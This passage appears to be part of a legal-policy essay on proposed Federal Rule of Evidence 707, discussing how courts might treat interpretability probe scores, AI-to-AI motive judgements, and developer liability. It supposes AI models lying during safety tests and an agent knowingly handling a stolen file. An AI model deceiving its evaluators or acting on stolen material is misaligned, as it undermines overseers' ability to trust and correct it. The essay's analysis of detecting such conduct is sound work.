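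The federal courts have spent several years considering a rule for AI evidence. Rule 702 requires expert testimony to be reliable, but a party might avoid that requirement by offering a computer's output without an expert, perhaps through a technician who ran the program. Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's standards to output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it.

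The drafters, a committee of judges and lawyers, opened the rule for public comment in August 2025. They held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Many commenters thought the original term, "machine-generated evidence", was too broad. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that a lawyers' association was concerned the rule could affect surveillance footage and location data, which courts routinely admit. Others worried that only rich litigants could afford the experts. In U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026), one witness reported finding no case in which anyone had offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that AI evidence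 was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) included a revised draft in its May report but did not recommend adopting it. In June, the committee above it agreed to leave the rule for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. At an October meeting, a panel of experts struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" evidence from the ordinary use of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that by November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

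The revised draft would probably cover a probe's output. It defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives people set. A probe predicts whether an answer is a lie, although a lawyer might argue that its weighted sum influences nothing. A person who testified that a model knew a fact would need to be an expert, so the rule would apply to a printout of probe scores that a technician handed to the court. If an expert explained the scores, Rule 702 would apply instead, as it does now. The draft ordinarily requires an expert anyway, so adopting it would change little for probes.

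The rule might matter more for one AI system's opinion of another. The motive tags in the Hugging Face investigation were an AI model's judgements about what 100 agents wanted, and the rule would presumably cover them if someone offered them as evidence without an expert. It would probably not cover the agents' own messages if they were offered only to show what the agents wrote.

The draft's explanatory note is more useful than the rule for judging interpretability evidence. It suggests that judges ask:

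- whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar to the case;
- what records the system keeps, and whether anyone can reproduce its output;
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system;
- whether the opposing side has access to it and enough information about how it works.

The note advises judges to exclude results in most cases if nobody can explain how the process reached them, but it allows studies showing a low error rate to make up for the missing explanation. That exception could help get results admitted from a probe whose thousands of weights nobody can put into words. The note does not mention interventions on activations or comparisons with random networks, both of which would matter in a dispute over mental states.

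### Withholding a model, suing a company, blaming a system

A company deciding whether to release a model does not have to prove anything beyond reasonable doubt. It should wait if the expected harm exceeds the cost of waiting:

probability of the problem × harm if it is real > cost of delay

If the harm would be 50 times the cost, a 2 per cent chance is enough. A civil court usually requires a claim to be more likely true than not. For the criminal standard, 95 per cent again serves as an illustration. The table uses the probe that catches 95 per cent of lies and has a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. It shows how much one alarm would raise someone's belief that the model had lied.

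| Belief before the alarm | Belief after it | Above 2%? | Above 50%? | Above 95%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | No | No | No |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | Yes | No | No |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 in 5 | 96% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A developer can thus reasonably delay a release because of evidence that would be too weak for any court. It needs stronger evidence to rely on a probe raising no alarm. If it initially puts the chance that the model lied in a safety test at 10 per cent and the probe raises no alarm, its estimate should fall to about 0.6 per cent, which is low enough for release. But if the probe really misses half of all lies in that setting, the figure is 5.3 per cent and the developer should wait. Missed lies are therefore the main danger when someone uses a probe to clear a model, rather than the false alarms that matter most in accusing one.

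In a case against a company, the model's state is only part of the argument. A company may be negligent because it should have foreseen a harm, whatever the model represented. It could also matter whether the company avoided looking inside the model. According to Just Security, an online law journal, prosecutors can sometimes prove a mental state by showing wilful blindness, where a defendant deliberately avoids learning the facts that would make its conduct unlawful. A developer that switched off a reliable probe after its first alarms might fit that description. Without a rule like this, a company would have a reason not to examine its models, since anything it found could count against it.

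Cooper and colleagues report a suggestion that courts treat an AI system as an employee and its user as the employer. An employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits at work even if the employer did nothing wrong, so this approach avoids the question of intent only for the employer. If the wrong is fraud, somebody still has to show that the "employee" intended to deceive, which makes evidence about the model's state important. Mukherjee and Chang point to another precedent, in which courts combine what several employees knew or did to establish a company's intent, even when no single employee was culpable. That could help a court combine an engineer's partial knowledge with a manager's decision, but it would not establish whether the model's own state should be added to theirs.

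Blaming the AI system itself would require the most evidence. Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch have explored whether an AI system could have the mens rea for a crime, though they conclude that changing the laws that apply to people would be better than punishing AI. According to Ashton, they recognise that courts would need a definition of AI intent to use as a test, and they take theirs from the philosopher Michael Bratman rather than from criminal law. Courts have so far been cautious about treating an AI system as an agent, according to *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025). The law can also attribute intent to a machine without finding that it has any. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) discuss "machine intent" in contract law as a fiction.

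If an expert met all eight conditions and proved beyond reasonable doubt that the document agent knew the file was stolen, she would have established something like the mental element of a crime, but not that the agent could deserve punishment. For Morse, the law addresses people who can understand rules and act for reasons, and a probe for one piece of knowledge does not test that capacity. It would also be unclear what to punish. Thousands of copies of the same weights may be running with different instructions, and most of those copies would never have processed the file. If the developer has retrained the model since, the version in court may no longer have the disposition that led to the act. Deleting the original weights would destroy evidence needed for an appeal.
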